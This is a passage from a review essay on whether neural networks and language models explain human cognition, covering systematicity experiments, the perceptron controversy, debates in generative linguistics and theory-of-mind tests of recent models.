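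Lake and Baroni's experiment also had no human participants. They suspected that people would have no trouble with "jump", and Fodor and Pylyshyn had likewise relied on examples that seemed obvious.

### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni (2023) filled this gap with a different kind of training in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no added machinery for symbols, and trained it on 100,000 small problems, each with its own randomly generated language. In each problem the network received a few instructions with their answers and had to work out the answers to others.

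A word could stand for a colour in one problem and for an operation such as repetition in the next. Memorising meanings was therefore useless, so the network had to learn to infer them from examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. For the final test, Lake and Baroni fixed the network's weights and used a language whose rules had not appeared in training.

In one version of the test language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words are operations:

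- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a learner first works out that "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Lug" means blue, and "kiki" puts it in front, which gives blue, green, red, green.

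Twenty-five people learned the language online from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new instructions.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the sequence was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

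The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with its answers sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. When Lake and Baroni always took the most probable answer instead, the same network made no mistakes.

Lake and Baroni included typical human errors in the network's training, which makes the resemblance between its errors and people's less impressive. For some instructions, they gave the network a typical human wrong answer about as often as people gave it. The results show that a network can combine rules with human-like lapses, but not that the lapses have the same cause in networks and people. Instructions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the network, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten instructions.

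A program with explicit symbolic rules did as well as the network. It used the correct grammar and sometimes made the same kinds of slips as people. Lake and Baroni scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to all the human answers, so a score closer to zero is better. The network scored −358.1 and the symbolic program −357.2. On this task, then, behaviour alone cannot distinguish a network from a system that manipulates symbols.

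In a second experiment, 29 other people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without any examples. The network did much better than the symbolic program, scoring −693.1 against −1,008.5. But the network had trained on other participants' guesses about the same phrases, while the symbolic program had only three fixed preferences, such as giving different phrases different meanings.

Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN. With a version of the new training, the transformer got 99.78% of the withheld "jump" commands right, compared with 0.73% with ordinary training. But even with the new training, the network got all of SCAN's longer action sequences wrong, as well as all the new sentence structures in another benchmark.

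### Doing it and explaining it

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They had refuted the claim that a network needs special symbolic machinery to apply new words systematically. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why people are systematic, and their defenders can reply that building a systematic network doesn't explain this. Only one of two identical transformers became systematic, so the design of transformers cannot explain systematicity. Lake and Baroni agree that the ability comes from training and is not inherent in the network.

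Training could still explain human systematicity. If every child gets enough practice in combining new words with old ones, it is no accident that every adult can do it. Lake and Baroni point out that children become better word learners as they grow, and that their ability to combine operations seems to change between infancy and preschool age. However, they set out to model adults' skill, not how adults acquired it, and they accept that no child practises on thousands of artificial grammars. Their explanation therefore assumes that ordinary childhood experience has a similar effect, which they have not shown.

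Symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can easily write a symbolic grammar that allows "John" to be the one who loves but not the one who is loved. To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn have to assume that the mind's grammar uses general categories, such as "person", that can fill either role. They then have to explain where those categories come from, just as defenders of the network account have to explain where the right practice comes from. The symbolic account still has an advantage with longer sequences, because a rule for "twice" works at any length and the network's skill did not.

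### Two clocks

Suppose that a network did match people on every test of systematicity. It would be tempting to conclude that it works as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this inference, openly or by implication, in much of the research that compares networks with brains and behaviour. They set it out roughly as follows:

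1. If a model does what people do, its results will correlate with data from people.
2. Its results do correlate with data from people.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

Inferring that two systems work the same way because they behave the same way is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. It is like inferring from a wet street that it must have rained. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look alike and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Nobody could learn how the first works by opening the second. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

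Guest and Martin also object that researchers count successes and excuse failures. An image-recognition network may label a clear photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers usually say that the network needs different training or another component, and seldom conclude that it does not see as people do. Kodner and colleagues argue that a network that worked as people do should behave as they do, so a clear difference in behaviour is evidence against a shared mechanism.

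Networks can still be relevant to psychology even if they produce an ability differently from people. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that one can accept that different mechanisms produce the same ability and still think that neuroscience and network models matter to theories of mind. Guest and Martin accept that a good fit to human data is necessary, and object only to treating it as sufficient.

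### How much a match is worth

A match that proves nothing can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. Let M be the hypothesis that people use the model's mechanism, and E a test result. Then

P(M given E) = P(E given M) × P(M) / [P(E given M) × P(M) + P(E given not-M) × P(not-M)].

Suppose that before the test someone gives M a probability of 0.3. She expects the model to succeed with probability 0.9 if people use its mechanism. If they use another one, she still expects success with probability 0.6, because many methods can do the task. When the model succeeds, the probability of M becomes

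(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

Now suppose that the model instead shows a distinctive pattern of errors that people also show. She expected this with probability 0.7 if the mechanism is shared, but only 0.1 if it isn't. The probability of M becomes

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the error pattern is much stronger evidence than the success. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the result is if the mechanism is shared than if it isn't. If builders train a model to copy an error, they should expect to see that error whatever mechanism people use. The two probabilities are then about equal, and M stays at 0.3. The errors in Lake and Baroni's table have this problem.

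A system's resemblance to people is stronger evidence about how the mind works when it emerges without copying human behaviour. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* describes networks that learned to learn, and could then combine colours and animals in new ways. They did better when examples of one kind were grouped together than when different kinds alternated, and people show the same advantage on this task. Other mechanisms might also produce this advantage, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many rival mechanisms would not produce it.

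The same arithmetic applies to failure. With the first pair of numbers, a failure has a probability of 0.1 if the mechanism is shared and 0.4 if it isn't, so it lowers M from 0.3 to about 0.10. The failure changes M more than the success did, which supports Guest and Martin's complaint about researchers who excuse failures.

### Proxies and minimal models

Because evidence for a shared mechanism is hard to get, several researchers have proposed uses for language models that do not require a shared mechanism. What Ziv and colleagues call the Proxy View treats the models as stand-ins for a better but still unnamed theory of human language. On this view, if a model fails to learn a construction from a realistic amount of text, the theory would probably fail too.

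Ziv and colleagues tested eight language models on a peculiarity of English. "Who did you say loves Sue?" is grammatical, but "Who did you say that loves Sue?" is not, even though "that" is allowed in "Who did you say that Sue loves?" In a sample of 11,308 utterances to children, questions like the first occurred 13 times and questions like the second never occurred. Questions like the third occurred only twice, compared with 159 times for the same kind without "that". A child therefore has very little evidence that the second kind is forbidden while the third is just rare. The models, including a Llama model trained on about nine trillion tokens, scored close to chance.

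What we can infer about the better theory from this failure depends on how similar the two learners are. As an example, Ziv and colleagues sketch a theory in which the learner has a grammar of phrases from the start, looks for the grammar that describes its input most briefly, and understands sentences with a small working memory. A transformer is not designed with any of these features, so it might fail where this learner would succeed, or the other way round. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that using language models as proxies for their example would need careful justification.

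In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) propose treating language models as minimal models, which can change what people consider possible even if they do not resemble their subject at all. Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved them according to a mild preference, such as for at least a third of their neighbours to be of their own kind. The counters ended up in separate neighbourhoods. The model did not show why any real city is segregated, but it undermined the belief that segregation *must* come from strong prejudice.

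Suzuki and Sugawara say that such a model gives a how-possibly explanation, which only has to describe a situation that competent judges find credible, given what else they know. A how-actually explanation identifies the real mechanism. To give one, the model must also take the same kind of input as people and predict their behaviour broadly, and its internal activity must correspond to the brain's about as systematically as one person's brain activity corresponds to another's.

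They think that some object-recognition networks meet both conditions, but that language models so far meet neither. Language models predict less difficulty than people actually have with sentences that are easy to misread at first. The models' internal activity helps predict brain activity, but in one reanalysis, simple properties such as sentence length and word position accounted for much of this success.

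Suzuki and Sugawara place how-possibly and how-actually explanations at two ends of a continuum, and see training on a child's amount of text as a step towards how-actually explanations. This is only partly true, because more realistic training makes a network's success more relevant to what children could do, but the network may still succeed by a method that no child uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes a more limited claim, that models trained in plausible conditions and tested with careful controls can help evaluate hypotheses about language.

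### Model systems and their critics

Futrell and Mahowald describe language models as model systems that researchers can use to form hypotheses about how the brain handles language, though they don't think the models replace linguistic theory. They cite research on vision as a precedent. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells early in the visual system respond to edges. Much later, neural networks trained only to recognise objects developed edge detectors in their early layers, and their later layers resembled later stages of vision in primates.

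Futrell and Mahowald use Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's Contravariance Principle to explain why engineering should lead to the same solution as evolution. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many solutions. A hard problem may have only a few, because a solution must satisfy many demands at once, so two systems that solve it probably have something in common. In the example above, a harder task would reduce the probability of success without a shared mechanism. If that probability were 0.2 instead of 0.6, a success would raise M from 0.3 to 0.66.

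Their article appeared with 25 commentaries, and much of the disagreement is about this probability. According to Futrell and Mahowald's reply, Philip Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, because language divides into very different subproblems. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

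Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if sharks with easily examined brains arrived. They would have to reconsider what catching prey requires, and could ask whether the two ways of hunting have anything in common at a more abstract level. This is a good defence of studying language models, but it gives up some of the original claim. The dolphins would learn from the sharks what is possible and get ideas for new experiments, but they would not learn how dolphins hunt.

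Some critics object that networks could learn almost anything, and compare them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that could reproduce any planet's path. If these critics were right, success would be equally probable under every hypothesis and would leave M unchanged. But networks learned some of the impossible languages more slowly than English, so they don't learn everything equally well.

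Other critics dispute how much the models have achieved. Lidz and Howitt argue in *LLMs are not children* that formal linguistic theory still explains more about what human languages are like and how children learn them. By contrast, Lupyan argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that accepting the models' success may mean giving up long-held ideas about how to test knowledge of language.

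Tom McCoy raises the possibility that language models succeed because they have learned the structures that linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and would consider it a striking victory for formal linguistics. Until someone demonstrates it, they think the models' success favours the connectionists, who had expected networks to learn language from use. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have called a network that had learned these structures a mere implementation of symbols. But if it learned those symbols from text, it would also show where symbols can come from, which was Harnad's question in 1988.

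### When the next model succeeds

Futrell and Mahowald warn against what they call the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which treats the limits of current models as permanent. As a historical example, they cite how much space Pinker and Prince gave to the 1986 network's overlapping triples of sounds, a scheme that later networks abandoned. Another example is the "jump" test, on which accuracy rose from 1.2% to 99.78% in about six years, with the same two researchers reporting both results.

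The 1.2% result was still informative. It applied to recurrent networks trained in a particular way, and the comparison with "turn left" indicated what they lacked. Lake and Baroni had listed learning to learn as a possible remedy in the first paper. When a later model succeeds because its builders supplied what researchers had identified as missing, its success confirms the earlier diagnosis.

We can generalize from one system's failure to other systems only if the reason for it applies to them too. The 1986 network could never distinguish "algal" from "algalgal", because its code represented both words with the same units. This conclusion extends to every network with that code, however large, but not to networks without it. Lake and Baroni's 180 versions were all recurrent encoder-decoders that learned in much the same way, so they provide less general evidence than their number suggests.

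A model sometimes fails a test because the test is flawed. In 2025 Elliot Murphy and colleagues asked language models to imagine that "glart" could mean either a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald were not sure how to answer, but they report that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the intended answer and added a sensible qualification. An earlier model's failure on such a question is weak evidence that it lacks grammar, because many people who know English would fail too.

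Researchers can also use the prospect of a better model to excuse any failure. How legitimate the excuse is depends on the claim. A single success is enough to show that *some* network can learn a construction from a child's experience, and no number of failed networks strictly refutes that claim. The claim that people learn the construction as *this* network does is riskier. If the network fails a fair test that people pass, a better network will not rescue the claim, because it will be a different theory of how people learn.

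## How researchers responded to the machines

A neural network's failure on a fair test counts against only one theory of how people learn. But in the 1960s researchers treated a proof about one simple kind of network as a reason to give up on all of them, and the main American AI laboratories did little work on neural networks for more than a decade.

### Left, right and the newspapers

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed networks called perceptrons as simplified models of the brain. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented it to the press. A simulated perceptron correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or right of its visual field. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

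Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, explains that the perceptron grouped figures by how much they overlapped on its artificial retina. It could not have told triangles from squares of similar size if they had appeared at random on either side of the retina. Rosenblatt admitted this in print, and in 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems. He complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

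Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had gone to high school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences. In the early 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the work, and that they had thought research on neural networks was wasting money and effort.

### What the proof covered

Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, illustrates the best-known limitation of simple perceptrons with black and white stars and diamonds. One input unit turns on for black objects and another for stars. The output unit turns on if the weights from the active inputs add up to more than a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold lets this network pick out the objects that are black or stars but not both.

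No choice of weights will work. The black diamond activates only the first input, so the first weight must exceed the threshold by itself. The white star activates only the second, so the second weight must also exceed the threshold. The white diamond activates neither input and must leave the output off, so the threshold can't be negative. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the black star wrongly turns the output on.

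An intermediate layer solves the problem. In Pater's example, one intermediate unit activates only for the black star, and the other activates for anything that is black, a star, or both. Their weights to the output unit are −0.3 and 0.6, respectively, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. The white star and the black diamond each produce 0.6, which exceeds the threshold, while the black star activates both intermediate units and produces only 0.3.

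Everyone in the dispute knew that extra layers helped, but they were hard to train. Rosenblatt's procedure was guaranteed to find suitable weights for a single layer if any existed, but it didn't work with an intermediate layer. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important problem.

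Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He also questioned whether the perceptron's failures mattered to psychology. One of their hard cases was deciding whether a picture contains an odd or even number of dots. People can't see this at a glance in a newspaper photograph either, so a model of human perception need not be able to do it.

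### Why nobody fought back

By the time Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, most of the researchers who could have answered it had moved on to other work. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was applying its learning method to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had lost its funding for networks in 1966 and switched to the rival symbolic approach, building a robot controlled by symbolic programs. Widrow later called the book's proofs "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had been studying, but he had also had trouble making those networks work.

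Rosenblatt continued his work with little money. The Office of Naval Research made grants of around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, backed symbolic AI and could provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran concludes that the mathematics did not require researchers to abandon networks. In his account, Minsky and Papert prevailed because symbolic AI had the funding, the institutions and the digital computers. He documents this well, and he is right about the logic, since a proof about one layer does not extend to two. But he also holds, as a methodological principle, that one side's technical superiority can never explain how a controversy ends, because the controversy itself decides which side was superior. His own evidence counts against this. Nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train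 several layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless. Pater names better training methods as a main reason for the revivals of the 1980s and 2010s. He finds it hard to say how much of the earlier decline came from the book and how much from the field running out of ideas.

In 1976 Newell and Simon cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses as the main negative evidence for their view that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. This was weak evidence, because supporters of a rival approach had lost their funding.

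Accounts of the book's purpose also changed. In 1981 Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988, when networks were popular again, Papert said that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that networks were "universally bad", and that more than half of it reported things perceptrons *could* do. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran treats these changing accounts as further evidence that the results had always been open to more than one reading.

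### Two fields that ignored each other

Chomsky and Rosenblatt both published their founding works in 1957, when each was about to turn 29. According to Pater, they never met, and neither seems to have influenced the other's research. A 1978 report on cognitive science for the Sloan Foundation cited no research on neural networks. When the University of Minnesota ranked the century's 100 most influential works in the field in 2000, Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* came first, Minsky and Papert's critique came 74th, and nothing by Rosenblatt made the list.

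The two traditions clashed over the past-tense network of 1986. Linguists came to regard Pinker and Prince's critique much as AI researchers had regarded *Perceptrons*, and many took it as a reason to dismiss neural networks in general. Unlike the readers of *Perceptrons*, however, these linguists did not control the money or computers that network researchers needed, and new past-tense networks kept appearing.

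Some researchers from opposing sides began to work together. Alan Prince and the connectionist Paul Smolensky, who had been opponents in the 1980s, introduced Optimality Theory in 1993. It explains the forms of words by competing constraints, where a stronger constraint overrides a weaker one. The constraints are explicit, as Prince would have wanted, but they interact rather like the positive and negative weights in a network. Pater takes this as a sign that both sides learned from the dispute. He also warns that generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, is unlikely to explain how children learn language if it stays separate from research on statistical learning.

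### Mechanised thinking or a narrower word

In 1950 Shannon predicted that a good chess program would make people either accept mechanised thinking or "further restrict" what they meant by thinking, and people have since done both.

Some researchers applied mental terms to machines very early. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon used words such as "insight" for parts of a program. The same year *The New Yorker* described the perceptron as capable of what amounted to original thought. At the time, its public achievement was telling left from right. Other researchers narrowed what they counted as thought. Hofstadter had believed that chess required thought, but in February 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he concluded that a machine could play it without deep thinking.

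Hofstadter withdrew the test just as a machine was beginning to pass it, which looks like an unfair change of standard. In his defence, the test had rested on a wrong guess about how a machine would have to play. There was also an independent reason to distinguish strong chess play from human thought, since de Groot's grandmasters had considered very few positions while Deep Blue examined an enormous number.

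Publication dates help in judging such cases, because a criterion published before a machine met it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. Shannon wrote in the February 1950 Scientific American that the chief weakness of a chess machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. AlphaZero removed that weakness in 2017. Anyone who had argued that chess programs don't think because they don't learn should then have accepted that AlphaZero thinks or given another reason for denying it.

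In 1957 Chomsky wrote that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as equally remote from English, since neither had ever occurred. In 2000 Fernando Pereira used a statistical model to show that this was false, and most language models give the first sentence a higher probability. Hao (2025) argues in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* that Chomsky's real target was any theory of learning that fails to explain how people go beyond the sentences they have heard. Chomsky had already explained himself this way in 1969, three decades before Pereira's result.

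In 2023 Chomsky complained that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. This objection, that the models are too powerful, differed from his 1957 objection that statistical models were too weak. But he was applying an old standard, since Hao quotes him as saying in 1968 that a theory of grammar should define what could be a human language. He did not have good evidence that the models failed to meet that standard.

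### Is generative linguistics in crisis?

Piantadosi attacked Chomsky's approach in 2023. Cristiano Chesi, who works within that approach, calls the attack ruthless in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024) and says that generative linguists deserve it.

His doubts predated ChatGPT. In November 2013 he helped organise a meeting in Pavia where leading linguists tried to list the main unsolved problems in syntax. After two days and 16 talks, they could not fit the problems into one consistent framework, because the solution to one often contradicted the assumptions behind another.

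Chesi mainly criticises Minimalism, Chomsky's programme since the 1990s, which tries to explain grammar with as few operations as possible. The central operation, Merge, joins two items into a unit. To build "Alice scolds Bill", it joins "scolds" with "Bill" and then adds "Alice". But if nothing else restricts Merge, it could also join "Alice" with "Bill" first. Chesi objects that linguists have not stated such restrictions precisely or consistently enough. As a result, they can't test Minimalism in its usual form on SyntaxGym, for example, a public collection of about 4,000 sentences that researchers routinely use to compare language models.

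Butt (2025) replies that Chesi writes "generative linguists" when he means only Minimalists. Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, makes the same point and adds that other branches of generative grammar have long been rigorously formalised, often in collaboration with computational linguists. If there is a crisis, it is therefore in one branch, though the most prominent one.

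Ramchand also denies that language models have refuted anything essential, or that they are theories at all. She discusses an analogy of Piantadosi's, in which physicists do not know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* or with its square. They could write

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

and let the data determine α. A value of 0 would select the inverse-square law. Piantadosi regards training a network as the same kind of search among theories, on a vast scale. Ramchand answers that a network can approximate any computable function, so it might predict the force perfectly while nobody could recover the law from its weights. She calls the habit of settling for such predictions "dataism" and considers it the real threat to linguistics.

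She is right that a prediction is not yet an explanation, but her argument from approximation is weaker. Even if a network could represent any function, training might not find it, and networks learn some invented languages more slowly than others. Researchers have also worked out parts of how a network produces its answers, such as the look-ahead in Leela's chess network.

Ramchand says few working syntacticians now believe that people are born with a detailed blueprint of grammatical rules. By 2002 Chomsky himself had retreated to the much smaller claim that people are born with a capacity for recursion, which lets them build phrases inside phrases. She suggests that advances in genetics and brain science may have prompted this change, which came too early for language models to have caused it. The smaller claim is more plausible but harder to test with a neural network, because it predicts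 much less about what children can learn from a given amount of speech.

Ramchand concedes a good deal to Chesi. She writes that generative grammar set out to study the mind but has not seriously engaged with cognitive science, and has spent its effort arguing "that it should not be required to try". She wants theories that also predict how people process sentences, and she welcomes neural networks as tools for testing those theories.

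### Products, grants and students

Hao thinks more rigour will not save generative linguistics, because the success of a science is partly social. Hao argues that commercial success prompted Piantadosi to respond in 2023, four years after OpenAI had publicised its text generator. The timing is consistent with that, but the models had also improved greatly in those four years, which is a simpler explanation. GPT-3, for example, handled parasitic gaps much better than GPT-2 had.

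In *Large Language Models*, Stefan Müller (2025) holds that the models do not refute Chomsky, since they differ from brains in many ways, but that their success in applications makes it seem more plausible to linguists and laymen that he was wrong about innateness. Some engineers go further and think they can do without linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald say this view is widespread in their experience, and they call it short-sighted.

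The evidence about funding is firmer. Hao cites historians who trace much of the early growth of generative linguistics to American defence spending in the 1960s. Much of the money at MIT was meant for research on machine translation, and it stopped when the government began to demand military relevance. The same demand hurt Rosenblatt. In a 1971 tribute, the head of his division at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military use, but Rosenblatt had already been struggling for years to attract larger grants. Generative linguistics also lost this support but still flourished, probably in part because linguists, unlike Rosenblatt, did not need expensive machines.

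The number of researchers who changed their minds is unknown. Neither Hao nor Ramchand cites a survey of what linguists or cognitive scientists think about neural networks, and one may not exist. The University of Auckland's *Survey of Linguists' Views on Processes of Language Change* asks about major debates in the field, but its subject is how languages change.

Individual cases show that a field can change before its older members retire. The robot builders at the Stanford Research Institute changed course in mid-career when their money ran out, and Prince and Chesi also changed course in mid-career. A research programme also needs recruits. Minsky said in 1981 that he and Papert had solved all the easy problems about perceptrons and left nothing for students to do, so ten years passed without another significant paper. He was exaggerating, since Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and others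 published important work on networks in the 1970s, but they worked far from the centres where most AI students trained. Hao sees a similar danger for generative linguistics, however good its theories are, because young scholars who want socially useful work or a permanent job may choose another field.

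## Judging cognition in today's models

People who judged these machines often made one of two errors. Some declared that a machine could not do something, as Minsky and Papert did when they guessed that adding layers to perceptrons would be "sterile". Others concluded from a machine's success that it worked as people do, as Newell and Simon did when they treated their programs as evidence about the brain's elementary processes. Both errors have reappeared in arguments about language models, most clearly in the dispute over whether the models can track what people believe.

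### Where Sally will look

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket has separated Sally's belief from the facts. Children usually begin to do this at about four.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 handled false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. He later made the test stricter by adding control stories in which the character's belief is true and requiring a model to get all eight stories in a set right to earn credit. GPT-4 solved 75% of the sets. Kosinski argued that either the models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists have used for decades do not measure it.

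In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories in ways that should not confuse anyone who understands beliefs. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe the label. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 had passed both. The table shows the probability it gave to the original answer after each change had made that answer wrong.

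| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes him | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
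| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, though its average is above 99%. He also had to correct one of his own results, because an accidental extra space in a prompt had changed GPT-3.5's answer about which food Sam loves from popcorn to chocolate.

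The argument assumes that people would pass the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) with 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly, so Ullman's finding held, but some of his changes were evidently less trivial than they looked. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen modified the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still be able to reason about beliefs.

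Strachan and colleagues also gave a wider set of tests to people and to three models. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about misdirection. It did badly only on faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that it could not tell from the story. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, scored higher than people on the faux pas test.

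Further tests reversed both results. When the researchers asked whether it was more *likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could draw the inference but had not committed to an answer. LLaMA2's lead disappeared when they varied how likely the character was to know. The model had apparently tended to answer "didn't know" whatever the story said, which was always correct in the original test.

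### Altered stories and new games

Those models are now several generations old. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories for seven of Ullman's eight changes, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini, which all write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were mostly right on five of the changes. Claude scored ten out of ten points with its reasoning switched on and seven with it off.

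The models still did badly when the containers were transparent or when "in" was changed to "on". GPT-5 earned half marks for the transparent containers, and no other model earned any marks on either change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Claude may also have followed a familiar script. But De Haan's team did not test people on these stories, and after Strachan and colleagues' result, we cannot assume that people would do well.

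In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) avoided familiar scripts by making models act on beliefs instead of describing them. The model plays a text game with a teammate against two opponents. Players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, one player must name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model may tell someone what the container holds, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point. If the teammate must answer but left before the contents last changed, the model should tell him. If he saw everything, it should pass. If the model was outside while others stayed in the room, it should ask.

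Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to act without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest models tracked what a teammate knew about as well as humans did, but none was much better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were nearly perfect at everything tested.

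When asked in words, six models that answered without reasoning correctly identified the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. This is the classic Sally-Anne question. Yet models in the same condition chose the right action only 64% of the time when they had to distinguish true beliefs from false ones. That figure rose to 97% when Ackerman listed what each player knew. The models could therefore use the information once they had it, but had difficulty working it out from the story in a form that could guide an action.

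The errors also give some evidence that the models really track what characters know. Models that could do the task scored lower when a character's knowledge changed more times, but not when more irrelevant events were added. A model that only matched surface patterns would have no obvious reason to show this difference. The comparison with people is rougher, since Ackerman had only ten participants, all recruited through online groups interested in AI safety, and used them mainly to check that the game made sense.

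Games also let researchers study how a player reaches a decision. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. A program that adapted to the player's expectations played the employer, who chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game and outperformed them in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted to how deeply its opponents reasoned.

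Older models improved greatly when a prompt made them predict the employer's choice first. Sohail and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning about the opponent, but their figures make that doubtful for two of the three models. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both earned much more than before. Across all groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking also earned more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

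Some weaknesses are specific to older systems. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 model matched human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a 2023 test about who knows what in a group conversation and found that newer models had improved substantially but remained behind people. These results support claims about which models tracked beliefs, in which format, and with or without written reasoning, but not the general claim that language models can't track beliefs.

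Small models may be more useful than the best ones for learning about people. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 openly available models to find out how much of the ability to reason about false beliefs a learner could get from text. The best of the 41 chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and no model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of a character's knowledge on human answers.

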